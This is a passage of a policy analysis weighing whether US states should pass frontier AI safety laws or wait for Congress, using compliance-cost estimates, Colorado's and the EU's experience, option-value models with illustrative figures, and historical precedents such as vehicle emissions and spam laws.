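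A rough correction is to use Wagener's 20 percent in both parts of the estimate. If preemption raises adoption by a fifth, and tax revenue rises in proportion, then about $94 billion of the $561 billion comes from preemption. Adding the $39 billion in contract savings gives about $130 billion. With a 5 percent rise in adoption, the total would be about $36 billion. None of these numbers is reliable, because nobody has established how much state laws slow adoption, but the difference between the totals shows that the headline figure depends almost entirely on that unknown. The estimate also puts no value on any harm that state laws might prevent.

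CCIA has an interest in a high figure. It lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes, and it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026. Still, Schruers's point about fixed costs is sound whether or not the $600 billion figure is accurate.

### How much of the cost falls on frontier developers

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. His data was last updated on July 10, 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the 131 could not have included any of the three frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois now have. His count covers state AI legislation in general, most of which would remain whether or not another state passed a frontier law.

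Other versions of the argument have the same gap. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium* claims that businesses that deploy AI systems cannot comply with 50 state laws. Schruers's example of age verification concerns online services. A frontier law with a threshold of 10^26 operations puts no direct duty on a small company that buys access to someone else's model. The law could still hurt such a company indirectly if a developer raised its prices or withdrew a model from the state.

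Suppose each state law required a frontier developer to hire five extra compliance staff at $300,000 a year each, or $1.5 million in all. Fifty such laws would cost the developer $75 million a year. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, and a company at that threshold would see its annual development spending rise by a little over 2 percent. For a company at the middle tier's $1 billion threshold, the increase would be more than 20 percent. A state that copied an existing law would add much less, so differing rules could hurt a smaller frontier developer only if many states passed laws that each required separate work.

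A large developer would probably be hurt less by extra paperwork than by two states requiring incompatible safeguards, or by one state being able to stop a release. A legislator can still write a state law and avoid most of that harm by leaving out the powers to require safeguards and stop releases.

### What federal agencies know

Testers can't judge whether a model could give someone real help with a biological weapon unless they know which steps in making one are hard. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Federal agencies also have intelligence about who is trying to steal American models and what foreign models can do. Kwon argued on this basis that the federal government should be the one to regulate frontier AI, and it is probably the best reason to defer.

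The federal government has also made testing part of its policy. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the White House plan, lists model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the federal standards agency, tests models in cooperation with developers. Fifty states could not each build such a unit, and few of the necessary experts would want to work for a state legislature.

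But a state can do useful work without secret knowledge, since any competent official can check whether a company published a safety framework or reported an incident on time. Expertise matters when an official has to decide whether the framework is good enough, so the argument counts most against a state that wants to approve or reject models itself.

Federal expertise is also less settled than supporters of this argument assume. Nine months after Newsom mentioned the AI Safety Institute in September 2024, the Trump administration turned it into the present Center, changing its name and dropping much of its original mission. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who favors a strong federal law, questioned whether existing agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. In Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026),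 four governors similarly admitted that they did not think government understood AI well enough to regulate it. They were talking about government in general, so their doubt applies to the federal government too.

A government that knows how to test a model may still lack the power to make its developer fix it. At the end of 2026, a state that defers to existing federal guidance is largely relying on the companies' voluntary accord with the White House. Officials met the signatories in December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by December 31, 2026, and to adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. These are real steps, and they would come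 sooner than any new state law could take effect, but the companies have only promised to take them.

### Early rules can be wrong

A legislature that writes rules for a new technology has to guess which risks will matter and which safeguards will work. In January 2025, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, was skeptical that a state has to do something about AI, "because the question is, what do you want to do?" Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* (2025) found similar caution among the governors of California, New York and Colorado. All four have signed AI laws since then, so their doubts delayed these laws but did not prevent them.

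In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, one of the first broad state laws on AI. It required companies to complete yearly impact assessments and to take reasonable care that "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, did not discriminate. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state.

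Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend Colorado's AI law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that they first moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, though no court had yet decided whether the law was constitutional. Legislators passed a replacement in under two weeks, based on recommendations from a group that Governor Polis had convened, and he signed it on May 14.

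The replacement for Colorado's AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also gives people an explanation after an adverse decision, a right to correct errors and a human review.

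Colorado's experience is good evidence that an early law can be badly designed, but it does little to show that such a law is hard to undo. The 2024 act never took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026), so no company had to comply with it. It still caused two years of uncertainty and took up a great deal of the legislature's time, and companies may have wasted effort preparing for it. EPIC thinks the real mistake was the rewrite, which it said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". If EPIC is right, the danger of acting early is that industry can pressure legislators into dismantling a good law before anyone has tried it.

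The European Union had a similar experience with its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Duties for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready in time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. That law came into force on July 27, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had prepared on schedule had spent money more than a year earlier than necessary, which left them worse off than those that had waited.

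Both laws regulate uses of AI such as hiring and lending, so they cover thousands of companies and many kinds of decisions. A frontier law covers a few developers and mostly requires them to describe what they already do, so lawmakers have less to get wrong. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are more like an American frontier law, began to apply in August 2025.

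A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives better evidence of lasting harm. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps entering fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect in May 2018.

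The economists then modeled which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to create one. They estimated that, in the long run, the law reduced total app use by about a third and reduced consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by about as much. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

If the estimate is right, repealing the law would not bring back the apps that developers never made, and few people would notice they were missing. The size of the effect is less certain because the law reached the whole store at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison. Other changes in the store during 2018 could account for some of the drop.

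The study does not support the argument about patchworks, since small developers left even though the GDPR was a single law for the whole EU. The result also does not carry over easily to frontier AI. An app can cost a few thousand dollars to make, so a modest legal bill may be enough to make its developer abandon it. A company that spends $100 million on a training run is very unlikely to give up because it has to publish a safety framework. A broad or expensive frontier law could still discourage a new competitor from growing past the threshold.

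### Competition with China

The Trump administration's case for one national policy rests on national security and economic growth as well as compliance costs. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), he wrote that state overregulation was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". If one state's rule can bind the whole market, that state can slow the whole country in an international contest. States are not responsible for that contest because they do not conduct foreign policy, and a Utah legislator does not receive intelligence briefings on Chinese laboratories.

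The UK AI Security Institute's four-month doubling time for task length gives a rough measure of the possible damage. A state rule that kept a finished model off the market for 30 days would set its users back by about a quarter of one doubling. The country's technical lead would shrink by less than that, because the developer could keep building the next model in the meantime. A duty to publish a report on release day would cause almost no delay. The China argument, like the one about national reach, is therefore strongest against laws that can delay a release.

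The argument also supports a single policy, which could be strict. Even governors who want to beat China see safety rules as part of the effort. The National Governors Association's AI group, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, warns in its principles that the country will not win "if the public does not have faith in its safety", according to Townhall.

### The governors' division of labor

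The council published those principles on November 22, 2026. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, lead it. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Humans must stay in control'*, describes six principles:

- The federal government should address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it.
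- Policy should advance innovation and protect the public.
- Workers who face disruption should get help.
- Safeguards should match credible risks, with regular reviews as the technology changes.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other.
- Rules should not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market.

The governors also want the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. They did not list particular dangers, but this division seems to make the federal government responsible for most of what frontier laws aim to prevent: a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. All three risks begin with how a company builds and secures a model, and the harm from any of them would cross state lines. States would still regulate chatbots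 for children, software that screens job applicants, and fraud.

The White House wants to leave states less authority over AI than the governors want. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the administration's March 2026 framework as preserving some state authority over generally applicable laws, the siting of infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The governors also want to keep authority over private use, and they warned Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. The two sides are closer on frontier risk, where both want the federal government to take the lead, though the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious security breaches and safety incidents.

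Those reviews and reports are much the same duties that states have been writing into frontier laws or considering for them. A legislator could therefore cite the governors as support for leaving frontier AI to Congress, although the governors did not ask states to stand aside until Congress acts. *Governors Call for AI Action* (National Governors Association, 2026) lists promoting consistency across state frameworks as one aim of the principles, which assumes that states will continue to have their own frameworks. When Moore announced the council in October, he said the federal government had "a unique leadership role". *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that without that leadership, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

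## Weighing delay against error

A state deciding when to regulate frontier AI has to weigh the risk of harm while it waits for Congress against the risk of passing a bad law by acting early. Scholars have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about dams, factories and pollution. Their work shows that the right timing depends mainly on how permanent each choice is and how much a state would learn by waiting, though it can't identify the right date for a frontier AI law.

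### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government could change its course fairly easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because the effects become visible only once companies have built the technology into products and people use them widely.

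Legislators can use the dilemma to argue for acting now, because acting late has drawbacks, or for waiting, because people know so little early on.

Collingridge advised governments to respond to the dilemma by preferring decisions that they can reverse, correct and adapt, so that mistakes do less harm. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His advice gets less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his work in depth.

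For frontier AI, that advice applies to the technology as well as to the law. A legislature can, with effort, repeal a bad statute, but it can't get back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after a developer has published them and thousands of people have downloaded them.

### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of keeping a choice open. In their model, a government can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. The government doesn't yet know how valuable the land will be if developed or preserved, but it will find out before the later decision.

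Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in the first period and $60 million in the second. If left untouched, the valley will be worth either $100 million or nothing in the second period, with equal chances, so its average value is $50 million. An analyst who works only with averages would build the dam at once, because $60 million is more than $50 million, and expect $70 million in total. A government that waits can see the valley's actual value before it chooses. It keeps the valley if the valley is worth $100 million and otherwise builds the dam and earns $60 million. Waiting therefore yields $80 million on average, $10 million more than building at once, even though it gives up the first period's earnings.

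Option value is what the government gains by postponing a costly decision until it knows more. In the dam example, it is $20 million, the difference between the $80 million average with new information and the $60 million from the best choice without it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated the proof that option value is never negative, roughly because a decision maker is free to ignore new information. But option value can be too small to justify waiting. If the dam earned $30 million in the first period, building at once would bring in $90 million, more than the $80 million from waiting.

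The argument also depends on the information arriving. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whether or not the government built anything. That assumption is only partly true for a frontier AI law. A state can learn about new models and Congress's plans while it waits, but it can't learn whether a 3-day reporting deadline produces useful reports unless some government imposes one.

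In 2004, Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei applied the same reasoning to lawmaking, treating a new law as an investment. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list four conditions that favor delay in their model:

- The legislature cannot recover what it spends on making the law.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain.
- The law will be worth more later than it is now.
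- Its immediate benefits are small.

A frontier AI law clearly meets the condition about unrecoverable costs. It probably also meets the one about rising value, since a safety law can prevent more harm as models become more capable. The main disagreement is about the law's immediate benefits. A legislator who expects great danger from the models of 2030 but sees little in today's could reasonably want to wait. Someone who thinks current models are already dangerous would expect to lose large immediate benefits by waiting for the same information.

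Fagan and Khan add the possibility that a crisis arrives before the law does. In their model, people also take their own precautions, which make the law work better, and they take more when the law is due sooner. The possible crisis and the precautions are both reasons to set an early date. A developer might likewise hire security staff ahead of a deadline. But Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome, which is doubtful for a developer that would prefer no law.

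### When adopting the technology is the permanent choice

Parisi, Fon and Ghei asked when to commit to a law. The same reasoning favors caution about AI when it is applied to committing to a technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

In their model, a planner can switch each sector of the economy from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and nobody knows at first whether it will. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with how capable the technology is.

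A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain each year exceeds its expected annual loss. That loss is the lasting cost of being stuck with a harmful technology, multiplied by the currently estimated chance that a disaster will ever come, the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and the chance that the sector gets stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the estimated chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, the arrival rate is 5 percent a year and the chance of getting stuck is 50 percent, so the expected annual loss starts at 0.5 percent of the lasting cost.

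Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. With those figures, the 20 percent belief falls to about 13 percent after ten such years and 8 percent after twenty. The planner therefore starts adoption in the sectors where damage would be smallest and speeds it up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

The technology takes almost 60 years to spread if it improves by 3.8 percent a year. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and because a short delay sacrifices little when the future it postpones is long and prosperous. This result depends on large damages. If the damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

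In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The planner can correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies would not bear. If that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a while still helps.

Acemoglu and Lensman give a reason for government to regulate AI, but they do not compare states with Congress. Their remedies slow the use of AI, whereas most frontier AI laws require developers to publish and follow safety plans. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become better if regulation prevents misuse.

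The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true values are very uncertain. They chose the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10 percent. Their treatment of learning also fits frontier AI poorly. In their model, a year without disaster is evidence that the technology as a whole is safe, but a year without disaster from the AI systems of 2026 is weak evidence about later systems with new capabilities.

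### A model of one state's decision

A simple model can combine the two risks for a single state. Suppose a state law prevents some harm each year, costs companies money to follow, and may contain a mistake. Passing the law also has a cost, and the law ends when a federal law displaces it. All the values are invented, partly because nobody has good estimates of what a frontier AI law would cost companies.

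| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm avoided each year | $60 million |
| c | Compliance cost each year | $20 million |
| q | Chance that the law contains a serious mistake | 0.3 |
| e | Yearly cost of that mistake | $50 million |
| K | One-time cost of passing the law and setting up enforcement | $40 million |
| r | Discount rate, which makes later money count for less | 0.05 a year |
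| p | Rate at which a federal law arrives and displaces the state law | 0.2 a year |

The value of acting now is:

(h − c − qe) / (r + p) − K

The expected cost of mistakes, qe, is 0.3 × 50, or $15 million a year. The law's yearly net benefit is therefore 60 − 20 − 15 = $25 million.

Dividing that yearly benefit by r + p gives the law's total benefit. If r + p is 0.25, the total equals four years of benefits, or $100 million at $25 million a year. Subtracting the $40 million cost of passing the law leaves $60 million, so the state should act.

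If Congress is much closer to a deal and p is 0.7, the law is worth only about 1.33 years of benefits, or $33 million. That is about $7 million less than it cost the state to pass.

The law breaks even when $25 million divided by r + p equals $40 million, so r + p must be 0.625. Since r is 0.05, p is 0.575. Because p is a continuous rate, the chance of a federal law within a year is then 1 − exp(−0.575), or about 44 percent. With these figures, a legislator should act now if the chance is below that. A p of 0.2 is a yearly chance of about 18 percent, and a p of 0.7 is about 50 percent.

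The panelists who spoke in Washington on December 1 seemed to put the chance for 2027 well below 44 percent. But the model uses the same chance every year, and the real one probably rises after 2027. The model also counts only a federal law that displaces the state's. If Congress set a minimum standard, a stricter state law could survive, so p should be lower than the yearly chance that Congress passes any frontier AI law.

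### What a year of learning is worth

The model so far leaves out the best reason to wait, which is that the state may learn something. Suppose that after one year the legislature will know how to write the law without mistakes, and p is again 0.2.

A law without mistakes yields 60 − 20 = $40 million a year. Over four years that is $160 million, or $120 million after the cost of passing the law. If the legislature waits, it gets this a year later, and only if Congress has not acted in the meantime. Multiplying by exp(−0.25), about 0.78, adjusts for both and leaves about $93 million, which is more than the $60 million from acting now.

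All of that advantage comes from learning. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply to Fisher, separates the value of new information from the value of postponing a decision. If the legislature waited a year, learned nothing and passed the same flawed law, it would get 0.78 × 60, or about $47 million, so postponement alone loses $13 million. The new information adds about $47 million.

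But a legislature can also pass the law now and fix it after a year. The flawed law yields about $22 million in its first year, after discounting and allowing for the chance that Congress acts. The corrected law is worth 0.78 × $160 million, or about $125 million, from then on. The total is $147 million, or $107 million after subtracting the $40 million cost of passing the law, if the amendment costs nothing.

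| What the state does | Value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Passes the law now and never amends it | 60 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing and passes the same law | 47 |
| Waits a year and passes a law without mistakes | 93 |
| Passes the law now and amends it free after a year | 107 |
| Passes the law now and amends it after a year for $40 million | 76 |

In this case, whether the state should act now depends on how much it would cost to amend the law. If amending it costs as much as passing it did, acting now is worth $76 million, which is less than waiting is worth, so the state should wait. Acting now is the better choice only if the amendment costs less than about $17 million.

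If amending the law is free, the state ends up with the same corrected law whether it acts now or waits a year, so the choice affects only the first year. Acting now gains $22 million in benefits that year. It also costs about $9 million more than waiting, because a year later the state might not have to pay for the law at all. Acting now is therefore $13 million better. In this model, waiting is better only if the law, with its risk of a serious mistake, would not be worth passing if it could never be amended. Here, that risk would have to be above 60 percent.

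Amending a law can be difficult, as Colorado's long struggle over its AI Act showed. A legislature can draft a law to be easier to amend, but that also makes it easier for an industry to weaken. Companies may also hesitate to invest if they cannot rely on the rules, a drawback that the model leaves out. Anderlini's *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* compares laws fixed in advance with laws that adapt to the current technology. It finds that flexible law does better at intermediate stages of a technology's development, when the law needs to change, while fixed law does better at early stages, when a government's inability to commit itself does the most damage.

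A state can also spend money on preparing to act. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to govern very powerful AI now, before they know which rules they will need. In this model, hiring a few technical experts would make it easier for a state to pass and amend a law, and the state would learn more during any year it waited.

### How the chance of catastrophe swamps the rest

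The $60 million of yearly harm avoided (h) is the least reliable number in the model. Frontier laws are meant to prevent rare, very large harms, so estimating h means multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability.

Suppose the only harm in question is a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and that one state's law would prevent one in every hundred such catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6 percent a year, the law avoids 0.006 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, which is $60 million a year, the figure used so far. With everything else unchanged and p at 0.2, the value of acting now varies as follows:

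| Assumed yearly chance of catastrophe | Harm avoided each year, $ million | Value of acting now, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | −140 |
| 0.6% | 60 | +60 |
| 1% | 100 | +220 |
| 5% | 500 | +1,820 |

Raising the assumed chance from 0.6 to 1 percent adds $160 million to the law's estimated net benefit, while removing every compliance cost and every mistake from the law would add $140 million. At 5 percent, the state should pass the law even if it expected Congress to displace the law in about five weeks. At 0.1 percent, the law costs more each year than the harm it prevents, so the state should not pass it however long Congress takes.

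Nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to choose between these rows, as the testimony before the New York City Council showed. The assumption that the law prevents one catastrophe in a hundred is just as much a guess, and it affects the result equally. If the law prevented one in two hundred, h would fall to $30 million and the state would lose $60 million by acting.

Opponents of a state law can use the same arithmetic, since a legislator who accepts tiny probabilities as a reason to act must also accept them as a reason for caution. If a strict law pushed work toward less careful developers and raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in ten thousand, it would cost $100 million a year, more than the $60 million of harm it was supposed to avoid.

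It is more useful to calculate how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a particular bill. The bill in the example breaks even if it avoids $45 million of harm a year, which corresponds to a 0.45 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. A lighter bill that cost $10 million to pass and $10 million a year in compliance and mistakes would break even at about 0.125 percent, provided that it prevented as much harm. A legislator who is unsure about the danger can therefore support a cheap law with more confidence than an expensive one.

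A state could instead make companies pay for harm after it happens, so that legislators need not guess the right safeguards in advance. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many of the situations he models. Liability works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

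### Waiting for another state to go first

States can learn from each other's laws. In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis praised the federal system because a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) asked whether states left to themselves would run enough experiments, and the right ones. The state that tries a policy bears the burden of the trial, while its neighbors can learn from the result without sharing that burden. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting another go first.

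The model's figures show how this can happen. Suppose Utah and Ohio face the same choice, neither can easily amend a law, and a state that waits learns something only if the other has acted. If Ohio acts now and Utah waits, Ohio gets $60 million and Utah gets $93 million. If both wait, each gets $47 million a year later. Both would be better off if both acted now than if both waited, but each would prefer the other to go first. Utah does better to wait if it thinks Ohio has more than a 28 percent chance of acting, and Ohio can make the same calculation about Utah.

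A state can avoid this problem if it can amend its law at little cost. If it can pass a law now and amend it for free, it gets $107 million, more than the $93 million it could get by letting its neighbor go first.

In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen list risk aversion as another obstacle to state experiments. Governors take the blame when a law they sign fails, so they have a reason to wait and copy one that has succeeded in another state.

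The benefits of a frontier law spread across state lines too. Utah has about 1 percent of the country's people, so if a Utah law avoided $60 million of harm nationwide, Utahns would receive roughly $0.6 million of that benefit. Most of the compliance cost would also fall elsewhere, because the largest developers are in other states. But Utah would pay to pass and enforce the law, so a legislator who counted only Utah's gains and losses would probably leave regulation to another government.

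Callander and Harstad also predict that states will choose policies that differ too much. States that want to learn from one another should try fairly similar policies, so that each can use the others' results. But in the model, each state picks a policy that its neighbors will find less useful, to discourage them from free-riding.

The record on frontier AI fits these predictions only partly. California acted without waiting for another state, and New York and Illinois followed. Contrary to the model, New York moved its bill closer to California's, since pressure from industry can outweigh any wish to discourage copying. A fourth state can now study three existing laws, so free-riding is mainly a problem for duties that no state has tried.

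Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let states experiment and then make their policies more alike. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this kind of guidance is "not usurping the power of the states". A federal ceiling imposed before states have tried anything prevents the experiments, while a later one can adopt the version that worked best.

The possibility that Congress will copy a state's design makes going first more attractive than it appears under the formula, which counts no benefits from a state law after a federal law displaces it. If Congress does copy the design, people in that state keep the protection and people in other states gain it.

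## What followed when states moved first on other technologies

After states moved first, Congress has sometimes copied their laws and sometimes replaced strict ones with looser national laws. On some subjects, it has passed nothing for decades. A state law can lead to a national rule if companies decide to follow it everywhere or ask Congress to replace it.

### When companies follow the strictest state

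In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the tendency of environmental product standards to rise toward those of a large, strict market. It starts when such a market sets a standard that companies must meet to sell a product there. Few companies will give up California, whose residents accounted for about one in eight dollars of American consumer spending in 2020, according to *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022). A company that stays has to choose whether to make one version of its product or two.

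Suppose California's emissions standard adds $50 to the cost of a car, and a carmaker sells a million cars a year in other states. Building all of those cars to the standard would cost an extra $50 million a year. If a second production line costs $100 million a year, it is cheaper to build only the cleaner car, and buyers in the other 49 states get it without their states passing a law. If the standard adds $200 a car, the carmaker saves $100 million a year by making two versions, and only buyers in California get the cleaner one.

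A company that already meets a strict standard may want other governments to adopt it, so that its rivals bear the cost too. In the 1980s Germany pressed the European Commission for tougher limits on car emissions. Germans worried about acid rain, but Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, note that German carmakers also exported heavily to the United States and were already building cars that could meet stricter standards.

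Cars are the usual example of the California effect, but they are a poor example of manufacturers making one version for every market. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, its negotiators still distinguished a California vehicle from a "49-state Federal vehicle", according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. California's car standards seem to have spread largely because other governments copied them.

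The statistical evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home, but they also warn that the well-known case studies may be exceptions. Within the United States, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied states' pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". But those costs include equipment for factories, and an Ohio factory does not have to meet California's factory rules to sell its goods in California. The finding is therefore a reason to expect the California effect mainly from rules on products.

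### When companies ask Congress for one rule

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that inconsistent state laws can lead an industry to support federal regulation. They cited the first major federal air pollution laws, which they traced partly to carmakers and soft-coal producers who feared stricter and conflicting state rules. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, call this "defensive preemption".

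Suppose a federal law would cost a company $30 million a year, and each state law costs it $10 million. With one state law in force, the company would rather Congress did nothing. With five, it pays $50 million and would save $20 million if a federal law replaced them all. A federal floor that left all five in place would save it nothing. The company therefore has a reason to support a federal law only if it is a ceiling.

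DeShazo and Freeman add that state laws also leave supporters of regulation unsatisfied, since much of the country has no protection. Both camps then go to Congress and bargain over how strict the national law will be. If the state laws are severe, the industry may accept a fairly demanding federal law to escape them.

The theory did less well as a forecast. DeShazo and Freeman expected state climate laws to help produce a federal one, probably soon and probably with tradable emission permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, a law review article, explains differently when Congress acts, arguing that older industrial states gained a competitive advantage when Congress imposed minimum air standards on less developed ones, whereas most states would have lost from a climate law, at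 least in the short and medium term. If that is right, industry's wish for a single rule is not enough to produce a federal law, and a legislator also has to count how many delegations represent states that would gain.

### Six cases compared

The gap in this table runs from the first state law to the first general federal law on the subject.

| Subject | First state law | General federal law | Gap | Result |
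|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | California, 1957 | 1965, with preemption added in 1967 | 8 years | Ceiling, with an exception for California and, since 1977, for states that copy it |
| Appliance efficiency | California, 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Ceiling, with waivers possible |
| Commercial email | Nevada, 1997 | 2003 | 6 years | Ceiling, except for state laws against falsity and deception |
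| Data-breach notices | California, 2002 | None | 24 years so far | Nothing |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Connecticut, 2013 | 2016 | 3 years | Ceiling |
| General consumer privacy | California, 2018 | None | 8 years so far | Nothing |

None of the six ended in a simple federal floor. Congress uses floors elsewhere, and the Clean Air Act itself generally lets states set tougher limits for factories. The Act treats new cars differently because a carmaker sells the same models across the country. Frontier models are more like cars than factories in this respect, so a ceiling is more likely.

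In 1967 carmakers asked Congress for a single national emissions standard, and federal health officials supported them. Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, but California's delegation won an exception for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. Moving first gave California a power no other state received, although Congress also cited the state's unusually bad smog. Ten years later Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. Carmakers have had to meet two sets of standards, rather than the one they wanted or the 51 they feared.

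A privilege like California's depends on Congress's continued support. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking federal permission for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and California sued.

In 1978, Congress told the Department of Energy to set national standards for appliances, but under President Reagan the department decided that most products needed none. Several states then wrote their own. Manufacturers negotiated a national law with environmental groups, and Reagan signed it in 1987.

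Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but it would take effect only if enough other states in the region passed similar laws. Vermont passed one in 2014 without that condition. As its start date of July 1, 2016 approached, General Mills and several other large food companies announced that they would label their products nationwide. Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but even a small state can change national practice if packaging products separately for it is enough of a nuisance. The food industry also lobbied for a federal law, and President Obama signed one four weeks after Vermont's took effect. The federal law still required disclosure, but it let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan.

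### Commercial email: a federal law with days to spare

In 1998 California passed an early email law, *AB 1676*, with an opt-out rule that let companies send unsolicited advertisements until the recipient asked them to stop. Washington State passed a law the same year with penalties of $500 a message for misleading subject lines and disguised senders, according to CRN's *California Governor Signs Nation's Toughest Antispam Bill*. By late 2003 more than 35 states had laws on spam.

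State laws did not stop spam. *Junk E-Mail* (Smith, 2004), a Congressional Research Service report, cites an anti-spam company's estimate that spam rose from 8 percent of all email in January 2001 to 56 percent in November 2003. Some of it came from abroad, where no state could easily reach the sender.

On September 23, 2003, Governor Gray Davis of California signed SB 186, which replaced the opt-out rule with an opt-in one. From January 1, 2004, a company could not send an email advertisement to a California address unless the recipient had agreed to receive it or already did business with the company. Recipients could sue the advertiser as well as the sender for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The bill's author, State Senator Kevin Murray, told CBS News that advertisers were "findable", even in countries that had no treaty with the United States.

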